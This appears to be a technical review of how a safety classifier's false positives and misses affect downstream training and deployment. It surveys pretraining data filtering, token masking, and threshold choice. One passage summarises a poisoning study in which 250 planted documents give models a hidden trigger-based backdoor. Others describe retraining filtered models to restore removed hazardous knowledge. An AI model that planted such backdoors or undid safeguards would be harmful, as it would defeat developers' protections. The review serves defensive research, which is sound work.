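# Training and designing AI systems to tolerate the errors of an upstream safety classifier

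## What an upstream safety classifier is and how its mistakes reach other parts

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts items into safe and unsafe. An item can be a web page being considered for a training set, a user's question, a chatbot's answer, or a command for a robot's motors. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples, and it will misclassify some new items. Other parts of the system usually have to act on its verdicts, including the wrong ones. The classifier is then *upstream*, and any part that trains on its verdicts or acts after them is *downstream*.

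Engineers can reduce the harm from a classifier's mistakes by building a better classifier. They can also train or arrange the downstream parts so that a wrong verdict does little damage. The two efforts interact, because how strict the classifier should be depends on how much damage its mistakes do.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A typical safety classifier outputs a numerical score, and a separate rule turns the score into a verdict. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) writes the score of an output $y$ as $t(y)$, and the filter rejects the output when $t(y) \geq \tau$. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ makes the filter stricter.

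OpenAI's *Moderation* is a developer guide to the company's free classifier for text and images. In one example, the classifier scores a frame from a war film 0.86 for violence, which it flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals in their own rules rather than block content automatically. One reason is that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject.

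A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that it passes as safe. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

### Where the verdicts enter a system

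A classifier's verdicts can affect a model through its training data. A developer runs the classifier over a large collection of documents and drops, masks or sets apart whatever it flags. A false positive then deprives the future model of some useful text, and a miss leaves harmful text in place. These wrong labels, called label noise, are hard to trace afterwards because they show up only in what the finished model can or cannot do.

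A classifier's mistakes can also enter through a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the *policy*) produces outputs, and an algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely. If the reward comes from a safety classifier, a false positive penalises good behaviour and a miss rewards bad behaviour. This is worse than a one-off mistake because repeated training pushes the policy toward the kinds of harmful output the classifier tends to miss.

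Finally, the deployed system applies the classifier's verdicts to live requests, outputs and actions. A false positive causes a needless refusal or halts a task, and a miss lets the harm through.

An output filter runs after the text generator, and Ball and Haupt call the filter "downstream". But the generator is also downstream of the filter, in the sense that the filter's verdicts affect it. The verdict determines what happens to the generator's text, and if a developer includes the filter's score in the generator's training reward, the filter's errors also shape the generator's weights.

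Of the nine cases that follow, three concern training data: deleting flagged documents before pretraining, filtering individual tokens, and confining flagged knowledge to parameters that can be removed. Two concern rewards: correcting a reward to account for its checker's error rates, and training a generator for use with an imperfect output filter. Four concern live systems: robot controllers that train with a safety filter switched on, a second classifier that checks flagged exchanges, a less capable model that handles flagged requests, and agents that continue after an action is blocked.

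### A worked example

Take 10,000 items, 1% of them harmful, and a classifier with 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98 (caught) | 2 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

Both error rates are 2%, but the classifier makes 99 times as many wrong flags as misses because there are 99 times as many harmless items as harmful ones. Of its 296 flags, 98 are correct, which is a precision of about 33%.

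Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of harmful items in the stream. The same classifier would have a precision of about 84% at a base rate of 10%, but under 5% at 0.1%. Precision measured on a test set with many harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where harm is rare. In such a deployment, most of the flags that a downstream part handles will be false positives.

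### What a mistake costs, and where to put the threshold

Write $b$ for the base rate, $m$ for the miss rate, $f$ for the false-positive rate, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{flag}}$ for the cost of one miss and one wrong flag. If correct verdicts cost nothing, the expected cost per item is

$$b \, m \, C_{\text{miss}} + (1-b) \, f \, C_{\text{flag}}$$

If a miss carries a penalty of 100 and a wrong flag a penalty of 1, then over the 10,000 items the two misses add 200 and the 198 wrong flags add 198, for a total of 398. The total would be 10,000 if everything were passed and 9,900 if everything were flagged, so using the classifier is better than doing either.

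The threshold rule comes from looking at a single item. Suppose the item is harmful with probability $p$. Passing it has an expected cost of $p \, C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging it has an expected cost of $(1-p) \, C_{\text{flag}}$. Flagging is cheaper when $(1-p) \, C_{\text{flag}} < p \, C_{\text{miss}}$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{flag}}}{C_{\text{flag}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

With costs of 1 and 100, the cut-off is 1/101, or about 1%. These costs justify flagging even items that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, makes the same point with a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

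Suppose engineers rebuild the downstream part so that a wrong flag causes a loss of 0.1 instead of 1, perhaps because the user gets a slightly weaker answer instead of a refusal. The cut-off falls to 0.1/100.1, or about 0.1%, so the best filter is now much stricter. Suppose also that a lower threshold on the same classifier gives 99.5% recall and an 8% false-positive rate, which means half a miss on average and 792 wrong flags. When a wrong flag causes a loss of 1, the total loss is 842, compared with 398 at the original threshold. When it causes a loss of 0.1, the total is about 129, compared with about 220, so the lower threshold becomes the better choice.

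Tolerance of misses has the opposite effect. If a second safeguard cuts the harm from a miss from 100 units to 10, while a wrong flag still does 1 unit of harm, the cut-off rises to about 9% and the filter should flag less. The right cut-off therefore depends on which type of error a downstream part has learned to tolerate.

Tolerating wrong flags may itself add costs. If every flag, right or wrong, triggers a review that costs 0.5, and the review reduces the remaining damage of a wrong flag to 0.1, then correct flags also cost 0.5, and the same comparison of expected costs puts the cut-off at 0.6/100.1, or about 0.6%. This removes most of the apparent room for a stricter filter. Elkan warns that cost tables easily go wrong when their entries do not share a baseline, and the cost of handling correct flags is easy to omit by accident.

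The formulas also treat every wrong flag as equally harmful. But 198 wrong flags in one subject, such as virology, would do more harm than 198 spread across many subjects, because a model or a group of users could lose the whole subject.

A classifier's score is also often not a probability. Elkan shows how to convert a probability estimated at one base rate to another, assuming that only the mix of harmful and harmless items changes, not what each kind looks like. Suppose a developer trains the classifier on a set that is half harmful, and it gives an item a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. In a live stream with a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 99 that the item is harmful, a probability of about 8%. The same arithmetic in reverse converts the 1% cut-off to a threshold of about 0.50 on the classifier's own scale, and the 0.1% cut-off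 to about 0.09.

The expected cost depends on the base rate and the error costs only through the products $b \, C_{\text{miss}}$ and $(1-b) \, C_{\text{flag}}$. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) note that the ratio of these products therefore determines the whole optimisation problem. Cutting the cost of a wrong flag to a tenth moves the best threshold as far as raising the base rate from 1% to about 9%.

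### When the classifier changes

So far this section has treated the classifier as fixed. In practice its owner retrains it, and a downstream part that has adapted to the old errors then faces new ones. Reducing upstream errors often helps everything downstream, but engineers have known for some time that it doesn't always.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem from experience at Google and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model that takes a miscalibrated signal as input has probably fitted to the miscalibration, so an unannounced update that corrects the signal can make the model worse. The paper also describes correction cascades, in which one model learns to correct another's output and further models correct the result. Improving any one model can then make the whole system worse, which blocks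 further improvement. The paper presents engineering lessons without experiments, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce with the numbers above.

Suppose a monitoring script estimates the share of incoming items that are harmful. It takes the share of flagged items, 2.96%, subtracts the classifier's false-positive rate of 2%, and divides by the difference between recall and false-positive rate, 96%. This gives the correct answer, 1%. If the classifier's false-positive rate then improves to 0.5% and its recall stays the same, the share of flagged items falls to about 1.48%. The script still uses the old false-positive rate, so its estimate becomes about -0.55%, which is impossible. Entering the new rate corrects the estimate.

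Re-estimation or retraining is not always enough, though. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as an upstream update that lowers the upstream model's own error and yet worsens a downstream model *even after the downstream model has retrained*. They split the downstream error into three terms, any of which can grow:

- Upstream error grows when the new upstream model gets better at something that matters little downstream, at the expense of something that matters more.
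- Downstream approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the improved signal. A linear model, for instance, may separate two classes well from crude inputs and badly from accurate ones, if the accurate ones form a curved pattern.
- Downstream estimation error grows when the improved signal calls for more training data than the downstream model has.

Two upstream models may also make errors that offset each other, and a downstream model can exploit that. Correcting one upstream model then removes information that the downstream model relied on. This matters for any system that stacks safety classifiers, since a second classifier is useful largely because it errs on different items.

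Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a driving system. A model estimates disparity, the shift of each point between the left and right camera images, which is used to calculate the point's distance. Car and pedestrian detectors then work on the resulting 3D points. Changing the model's training objective cut its disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, but one car detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 even after retraining, probably because the new objective favoured nearby points and most cars are relatively far away. The same detector design, trained on pedestrians, fell further, from 34.42 to 27.64. In that case the fault was in the detector. When the researchers trained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new disparity model raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20.

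The loss for cars is small, and the car detector reached 68.06 with exact disparities, so a large enough upstream improvement would still have helped. But the experiment shows that not every gain in upstream accuracy helps downstream. Applying this result to safety classifiers is a reasonable analogy. For example, a new classifier that does better on insults and slightly worse on chemistry could score higher overall but serve a chemistry-focused downstream part less well.

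*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, the learned scorers used in reinforcement learning, whose accuracy is usually measured as the share of output pairs they rank correctly. It proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The lower bound on the time to reach a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the bound tenfold. The best reward model also depends on the policy it trains. Experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. The paper does not study safety classifiers in particular, but a strict yes-or-no classifier could easily give low-variance scores when the policy seldom misbehaves.

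An average can also hide which items changed. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classification, uses the term *negative flip* for an item that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If an update halves the 198 wrong flags in the example to 99, all 99 could be negative flips. A downstream part that had learned to discount the original wrong flags would not have been trained on any of the new ones.

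The most direct recent measurements on safety classifiers cover the reverse of this problem. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the classifier fixed and replaced the language model beneath it. Their classifier is a probe, a simple linear model that reads the language model's internal activations, with a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They tested 18 combinations of model update and dataset, in two phases of nine. In one phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight combinations. In the other, it doubled in two and fell by half or more in one. The phases differed in both the kind of update and the input format, so it is unclear what caused the difference in results.

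In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For the 9,900 harmless items in the example, wrong flags would rise from about 100 to about 1,500. A standard measure of ranking quality, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 combinations, so an engineer who checked only that measure would have missed the problem. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine combinations of the phase with the most failures, and required no new labels. Checking whether recall has dropped still requires labelled harmful prompts.

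*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) is more pessimistic about classifiers that read a model's embeddings (numerical representations of text). It reports that their performance collapses once the embeddings drift by about 1% to 2%, and recommends retraining the classifier with every model update. But it tested artificial drift under controlled conditions, whereas Shire and Kim tested updates that developers had released. The ranking held up in their tests, so setting a new threshold seems like the sensible first repair, with full retraining as the fallback.

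Improving a classifier can invalidate a threshold set on its scores. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a more accurate classifier whose scores OpenAI had also calibrated to reflect the likelihood of harm. Calibration changes what a score means. If the old classifier had been trained on the half-harmful set described earlier, an item it scored 0.9 would get a calibrated score of about 0.08 in a stream where 1% of items are harmful. A customer's rule that blocks everything above 0.5 would then let through an item it used to block. In its developer guide, OpenAI warns that rules built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

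Engineers can limit the damage in a few ways. Sculley and colleagues suggested keeping a frozen version of an upstream signal until someone has vetted its replacement, which means running on a stale signal in the meantime. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a gate that accepts an updated safety probe only if, on held-out data, recall has not dropped and over-blocking has not risen by more than preset tolerances. Such a gate protects the classifier's own error rates, but an update could pass it and still move the errors to items that a downstream part handles badly. *QUIVER* (2026), a framework for systems made of several AI components, tests the connections between components. It gives each connection a drift budget, the amount of upstream change beyond which engineers should re-test the downstream part. In its experiments the budgets ranged from zero to effectively unlimited,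 which suggests that some downstream parts need a re-test after every upstream change and others hardly ever need one.

None of these studies improves a safety classifier and then measures how a component trained on the old version's errors performs with the new one. Ball and Haupt, who train text generators against a particular filter, list this gap among their open questions, asking what happens when a generator trains with one classifier and then has to work with another.

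## Deleting flagged documents before pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. The simplest way to keep certain knowledge out of the model is to delete every document that a classifier flags and train on the rest.

A false positive often does the model little harm, because other documents cover the same material and the developer can add replacement text. The harm is greater when wrong flags cluster in one subject, or when the developer deletes a long, useful document because of one bad paragraph. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

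If the classifier misses a document, the model trains on it like any other and learns the unwanted material in full. Deletion therefore tolerates false positives far better than misses. By the previous section's argument about the relative harm of the two errors, this calls for a low flagging threshold, provided that wrong flags do little harm.

### Removing biothreat knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. It focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, so safeguards added after training are easy to undo. It targeted "proxy" knowledge, facts about virology and laboratory methods that are close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in themselves.

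Their filter begins with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted from papers on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, and about 92% of the pretraining documents did. ModernBERT, a small text classifier that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. They set its threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it cleared only documents with scores close to zero. Building and running the filter took less than 1% as much computation as training.

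A stricter version of the filter skipped ModernBERT and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Training ended with a shorter phase, called annealing, on text richer in science and instructions. In that phase, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents, and the blocklist with ModernBERT removed 4.96%. All models trained on 550 billion tokens in total, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their remaining text.

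To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, and dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a "cloze" version, in which the model sees only the question and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer. Random guessing would score 25% on both. They measured general ability as the average score on four benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of 57 school and university subjects.

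| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Hazard, multiple choice | Hazard, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist + ModernBERT | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Blocklist + ModernBERT | Blocklist + ModernBERT | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
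| Blocklist + ModernBERT | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

All four filters lowered the cloze score to roughly the level of guessing, but the multiple-choice score fell only a third to a half of the way there. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining score above guessing reflects skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge.

The strictest filter has the lowest average hazard score, by a small margin. Adding ModernBERT to the annealing phase nearly halved the deletions in that phase, raised the average of the two hazard scores by about half a point, and brought MMLU back almost to its unfiltered level. These small differences may be noise, since scores on the general benchmark LAMBADA rose by as much as seven points after filtering, and there is no obvious reason why deleting virology documents would help a model predict the last word of a story.

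### How precise was the filter?

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites this work to show how crude such filters are. It describes a hazardous-biology classifier with only 44% precision at 98% recall, which led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. These figures all appear in the original, but they are for the keyword blocklist, not the learned classifier.

The 44% is also a poor guide to what happened in training. It comes from a test set in which 36% of the documents were harmful, far more than in ordinary web text. The set also included web pages that the researchers had picked because the blocklist flagged them, so every harmless page among them counted as a false positive. On a test set without those pages, the blocklist's precision was 58%.

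The same web pages allow a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on real data. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 classify about 75,000 of them, and it labeled about 8,500, or 11%, as containing the target knowledge. The blocklist deleted about 34.5 million of 410 million pretraining documents. If the classified pages are typical of the deleted documents and Llama's labels are correct, around 4 million of those documents were harmful and more than 30 million were harmless.

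On this estimate, the filter removed nearly eight harmless documents for each harmful one, yet scores on general benchmarks barely changed. This is good evidence that false positives do little harm when text is plentiful, but not that they do none. The blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine", so the wrong deletions probably fell heavily on medicine and biology, where a general benchmark could easily miss a loss. O'Brien and colleagues also warn of effects that standard benchmarks do not capture.

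The 98% recall is more doubtful than the precision. The harmful documents in the test set were scientific papers, papers rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. None was a harmful web page that the blocklist had missed, so its recall on ordinary web text is unknown.

### Retraining and retrieval

Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by training their models further on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers, over about 10,000 steps. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one of the tampering tests. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered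 models' hazard scores unchanged.

This attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than compute. Building the WMDP datasets and tests, for example, cost over $200,000.

Shilov and colleagues measured how quickly a much smaller model, with 254 million parameters, relearned biology after being trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. It needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model. A stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science raised this only to 92 million. A model trained on everything and then treated with an unlearning method called RMU caught up after only 13 million.

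Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

### A better score on the wrong test

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models in a pair had the same number of training examples.

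At the threshold Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing gives 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code or prose. When they made the filter too aggressive, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology, where one would expect false positives to cluster.

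The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated synthetic ones and scored candidate classifiers by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model given written instructions about what to flag, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used the small one and also tried a two-step filter that combined the two.

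The two-step filter made things worse, because models trained on its output did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that written instructions may capture the idea of harm less well than labelled examples do. The result resembles the self-defeating improvements that Wu and colleagues described, except that here the classifier may never have been better on real documents. In either case, training a model on the filtered data is the only way to find the problem.

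### The case against strict filtering

The argument for a low threshold assumes that losing the deleted text does little harm to the model. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give a reason to doubt that this will remain true. They studied quality filters, which remove pages that look repetitive, garbled or uninformative, and asked which data produces the best model with unlimited computation.

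Researchers took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and about 50% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes over it. The researchers then added junk text, including documents with their words in random order. These documents slowed learning at first, but with enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better on most mixtures that included these documents than it did without them.

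For the whole of Common Crawl, they project that not filtering becomes the best option once training uses around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the estimate they cite for today's largest pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important while computation is scarce.

Mohri and colleagues measured how well a model predicts *good* text, so their result does not show that large models can tolerate the misses of a safety filter. A model does well on this measure if junk does not interfere with everything else it learns. A safety filter, however, is meant to stop the model from learning what the deleted text contains. A model could learn a weapons manual that the filter missed without getting any worse at predicting good text.

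If anything, the findings make misses look worse, because a model that can extract something useful from shuffled words will presumably extract more from an intact laboratory protocol. Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models handle bad data in components that don't interact with the components for good data. The bad data would then still be in the model. Shilov and colleagues create this kind of separation deliberately, directing what the model learns from flagged documents into parameters that they later delete.

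The findings do change how much a false positive matters. If a developer is short of text and even poor pages help a large enough model, deleting 30 million harmless documents is a real loss. But the quality filters in these experiments discarded half or more of the text, and a safety filter that removes 8% is a much smaller cut.

Deleting toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, may also do harm even when the classifier flagged it correctly, because a model that has seen little toxic text may be harder to train to handle it properly. According to Mohri and colleagues, Li and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that pretraining on toxic data gives a model better internal representations, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove later.

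In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues (2025) combine filtering with rewriting unsafe web text into safer versions and adding synthetic examples of refusals. O'Brien and colleagues report that both groups found filtered models sometimes less robust to certain adversarial prompts than unfiltered models given the same safety training. O'Brien and colleagues also ran their own attacks on the models of Maini and colleagues, and the filtered versions did not consistently resist retraining better than the unfiltered ones.

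O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works for virology but not for toxicity because the developer is trying to remove knowledge in the first case and a tendency in the second. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them cannot state it. Rudeness and willingness to go along with harmful requests require no particular facts, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. A model may also need to recognise what it is refusing in order to refuse well.

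This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results on both sides. It also matters for choosing the filter's threshold. If deleting a truly toxic document removes something the model needs for later safety training, then correct flags also do some harm, and a stricter filter could be worse even if it made no mistakes.

### How many misses are too many?

Even a classifier with high recall misses many harmful documents in a large corpus. With $N$ documents, a base rate $b$ and a miss rate $m$, the number of harmful documents left in the training set is $N b m$. If the corpus of O'Brien and colleagues contained roughly 4 million harmful documents, and recall matched the 98.2% from their test set, about 70,000 stayed in.

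That number looks alarming next to a result on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed in documents meant to teach a hidden behaviour, which was to produce gibberish whenever a fixed trigger phrase appeared. Each document had some normal text, then the trigger phrase, then random tokens.

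The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

If missed hazardous documents worked the same way, a filter would have to keep the number it misses, $N b m$, below 250. With 4 million harmful documents, the miss rate would have to be under about 0.006%, which means recall above 99.99%. In a corpus ten times larger with the same share of harmful text, the miss rate would have to be ten times lower. A classifier that takes little compute probably could not meet this limit.

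The results from O'Brien and colleagues' models do not support that prediction. The models scored no better than guessing on the cloze questions, even though perhaps 70,000 harmful documents remained in their pretraining data. That estimate is rough, but it would have to be nearly 300 times too high for the true number to be 250.

The likely reason is that all 250 poisoned documents paired the same trigger with the same response. Missed documents about biology cover thousands of facts, so any single fact may appear only a few times. This is an inference, since Souly and colleagues did not study missed documents. It also suggests that misses would be dangerous if they were concentrated. If a classifier reliably fails on one kind of document, such as forum posts that avoid technical terms, hundreds of copies of the same instructions could get through.

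An experiment by Shilov and colleagues shows how missed documents add up when they all teach the same skill. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by deleting the Spanish stories. When even a few Spanish stories escaped the filter, the model's Spanish improved quickly. A model can learn some Spanish from any Spanish story, whereas most virology papers do not contain the answer to a given virology question.

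Evidence from image generation, by contrast, suggests that the share of unsafe data matters rather than the count. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. When a collection of 8 million images included 96,000 unsafe ones, the model's outputs were unsafe 20.6% of the time on a mostly adversarial set of prompts. The figure rose to 26.2% when the same 96,000 images were in a collection of 1 million. With the share held at 1.2%, collections of 1 million and 8 million gave nearly the same result.

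In these experiments the proportion of unsafe images mattered, and their number did not. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Friedrich and colleagues kept the length of training fixed, whereas Souly and colleagues trained larger models for longer, and because a model has to learn something much broader to acquire a general tendency toward unsafe images than to respond to one trigger. If the proportion matters, a filter with 98% recall protects a large model as well as a small one, but if the count matters, it protects less well as the corpus grows. O'Brien and colleagues trained only one size of model, and they list scaling trends for filtering as future work.

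### Unsafe output without unsafe training data

Friedrich and colleagues also deleted every image their classifier had flagged. The resulting model still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time on the same prompts. On ordinary, safe prompts, the rate was about 1% for all the models, whatever their training data.

To test whether unsafe images missed by the filter explained the result, the researchers tried a much stricter one. They deleted any image flagged by at least one of four safety classifiers, which removed 14.7% of the collection. The unsafe rate fell only to 13.6%. A majority of other classifiers, which had not been used for filtering, classified just 1.0% of the remaining images as unsafe. The researchers consider this far too few to explain the result, and point instead to the model's ability to combine what it has learned. A model that can draw people, knives and blood may be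 able to draw a stabbing without having seen one.

This fits the distinction between precise facts and general tendencies. A violent picture can be made from common, harmless parts, and no threshold on a document or image filter will remove all of those parts. Replacing the component that reads the prompt with a safety-trained version reduced the unsafe rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, a larger reduction than the four-classifier filter achieved.

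## Filtering single tokens with imperfect labels

A document filter that correctly flags a medical article also deletes the non-medical text in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used a document classifier that flagged 18% of the documents in a web corpus as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so the filter would also have let through medical text in more than half of the documents.

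Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They wanted a model with knowledge of biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a proxy for weapons knowledge because models small enough for them to train have too little weapons knowledge for a loss to be measurable. They defined medicine to include symptoms, treatments, virology and human physiology, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical genetics.

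### Masking and removal

In ordinary pretraining, the model reads a text $x$ and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Let $m_i = 1$ if the classifier flags token $i$, and $m_i = 0$ otherwise. *Loss masking* drops the flagged tokens from the sum:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = -\sum_i (1-m_i) \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

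Suppose the text is "the nurse will insert the catheter after lunch", and the classifier flags "insert the catheter". The model still reads those three words and can use them to predict "after", but training never rewards it for predicting them.

*Removal* also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. If $\tilde{x}$ is the text with placeholders, the loss is

$$L_{\text{remove}} = -\sum_i (1-m_i) \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x}_{<i})$$

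The model's input now has three blanks between "will" and "after". Masking keeps the context coherent, but the model may learn something about medical words from having them in its input. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

Masking and removal also respond differently to wrong labels. When the classifier flags a harmless token, masking only keeps the model from learning to predict that token in that position, while removal also takes it out of the context for later tokens. When the classifier misses a harmful token, masking does worse. If it flags "catheter" but misses "bladder" a few words later, a model trained with masking can learn to predict "bladder" from "catheter", whereas removal leaves a blank in place of "catheter".

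### Where the labels come from

Labelling documents is fairly easy, since a large language model can read and classify each one. Rathi and Radford needed a label for every token, so they used a *sparse autoencoder*. This network represents a language model's internal activations at each token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features respond to a recognisable topic, such as pharmaceutical research.

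Rathi and Radford took a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and had one language model describe each feature and another decide whether the description was medical. After they dropped the features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, by four standard deviations or more. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which at least one of the features was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This step labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word. They chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, and they describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways.

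Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used 8.2 million tokens from it, half of them medical, to train a smaller classifier. This classifier is a linear probe on two small language models. One reads left to right and the other right to left, because the meaning of a word like "virus" may depend on the words after it. The probe's F1 score was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model of similar total size.

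Their document classifier had a higher F1 score, 0.941, but made the worse filter. F1 measures how well a classifier does its own task, and sorting documents is easier but less useful here.

### Results with the best labels

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They compared token filters with document filters by training 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of tokens filtered out. Among models equally bad at predicting medical papers, those trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers than those trained with document filtering.

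They also measured the damage to medical knowledge by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the compute actually used with token removal and about 1/30 with document filtering. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this kind of training, so the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters after token removal, and one with about 330 million after document filtering. Since 22 million is well below the 61 million parameters of the smallest model in the main series, the 1/7,000 figure is best read as an order of magnitude.

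Loss on medical text makes masking look better than it is, because masking acts directly on that loss, so the researchers also tested the largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and made no difference in other subjects. On open-ended health questions, token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of 10 or 20 (the paper gives both figures). One model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

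The evidence on retraining is less consistent. Rathi and Radford found that undoing token removal in the largest model took roughly nine times as much medical text as undoing document filtering, and undoing masking took about twice as much. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison between removal and document filtering on models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and found that removal took only 1.26 to 2.16 times as much text to undo. At the largest size, undoing removal took 230,000 tokens and undoing document filtering took 100,000, both tiny amounts.

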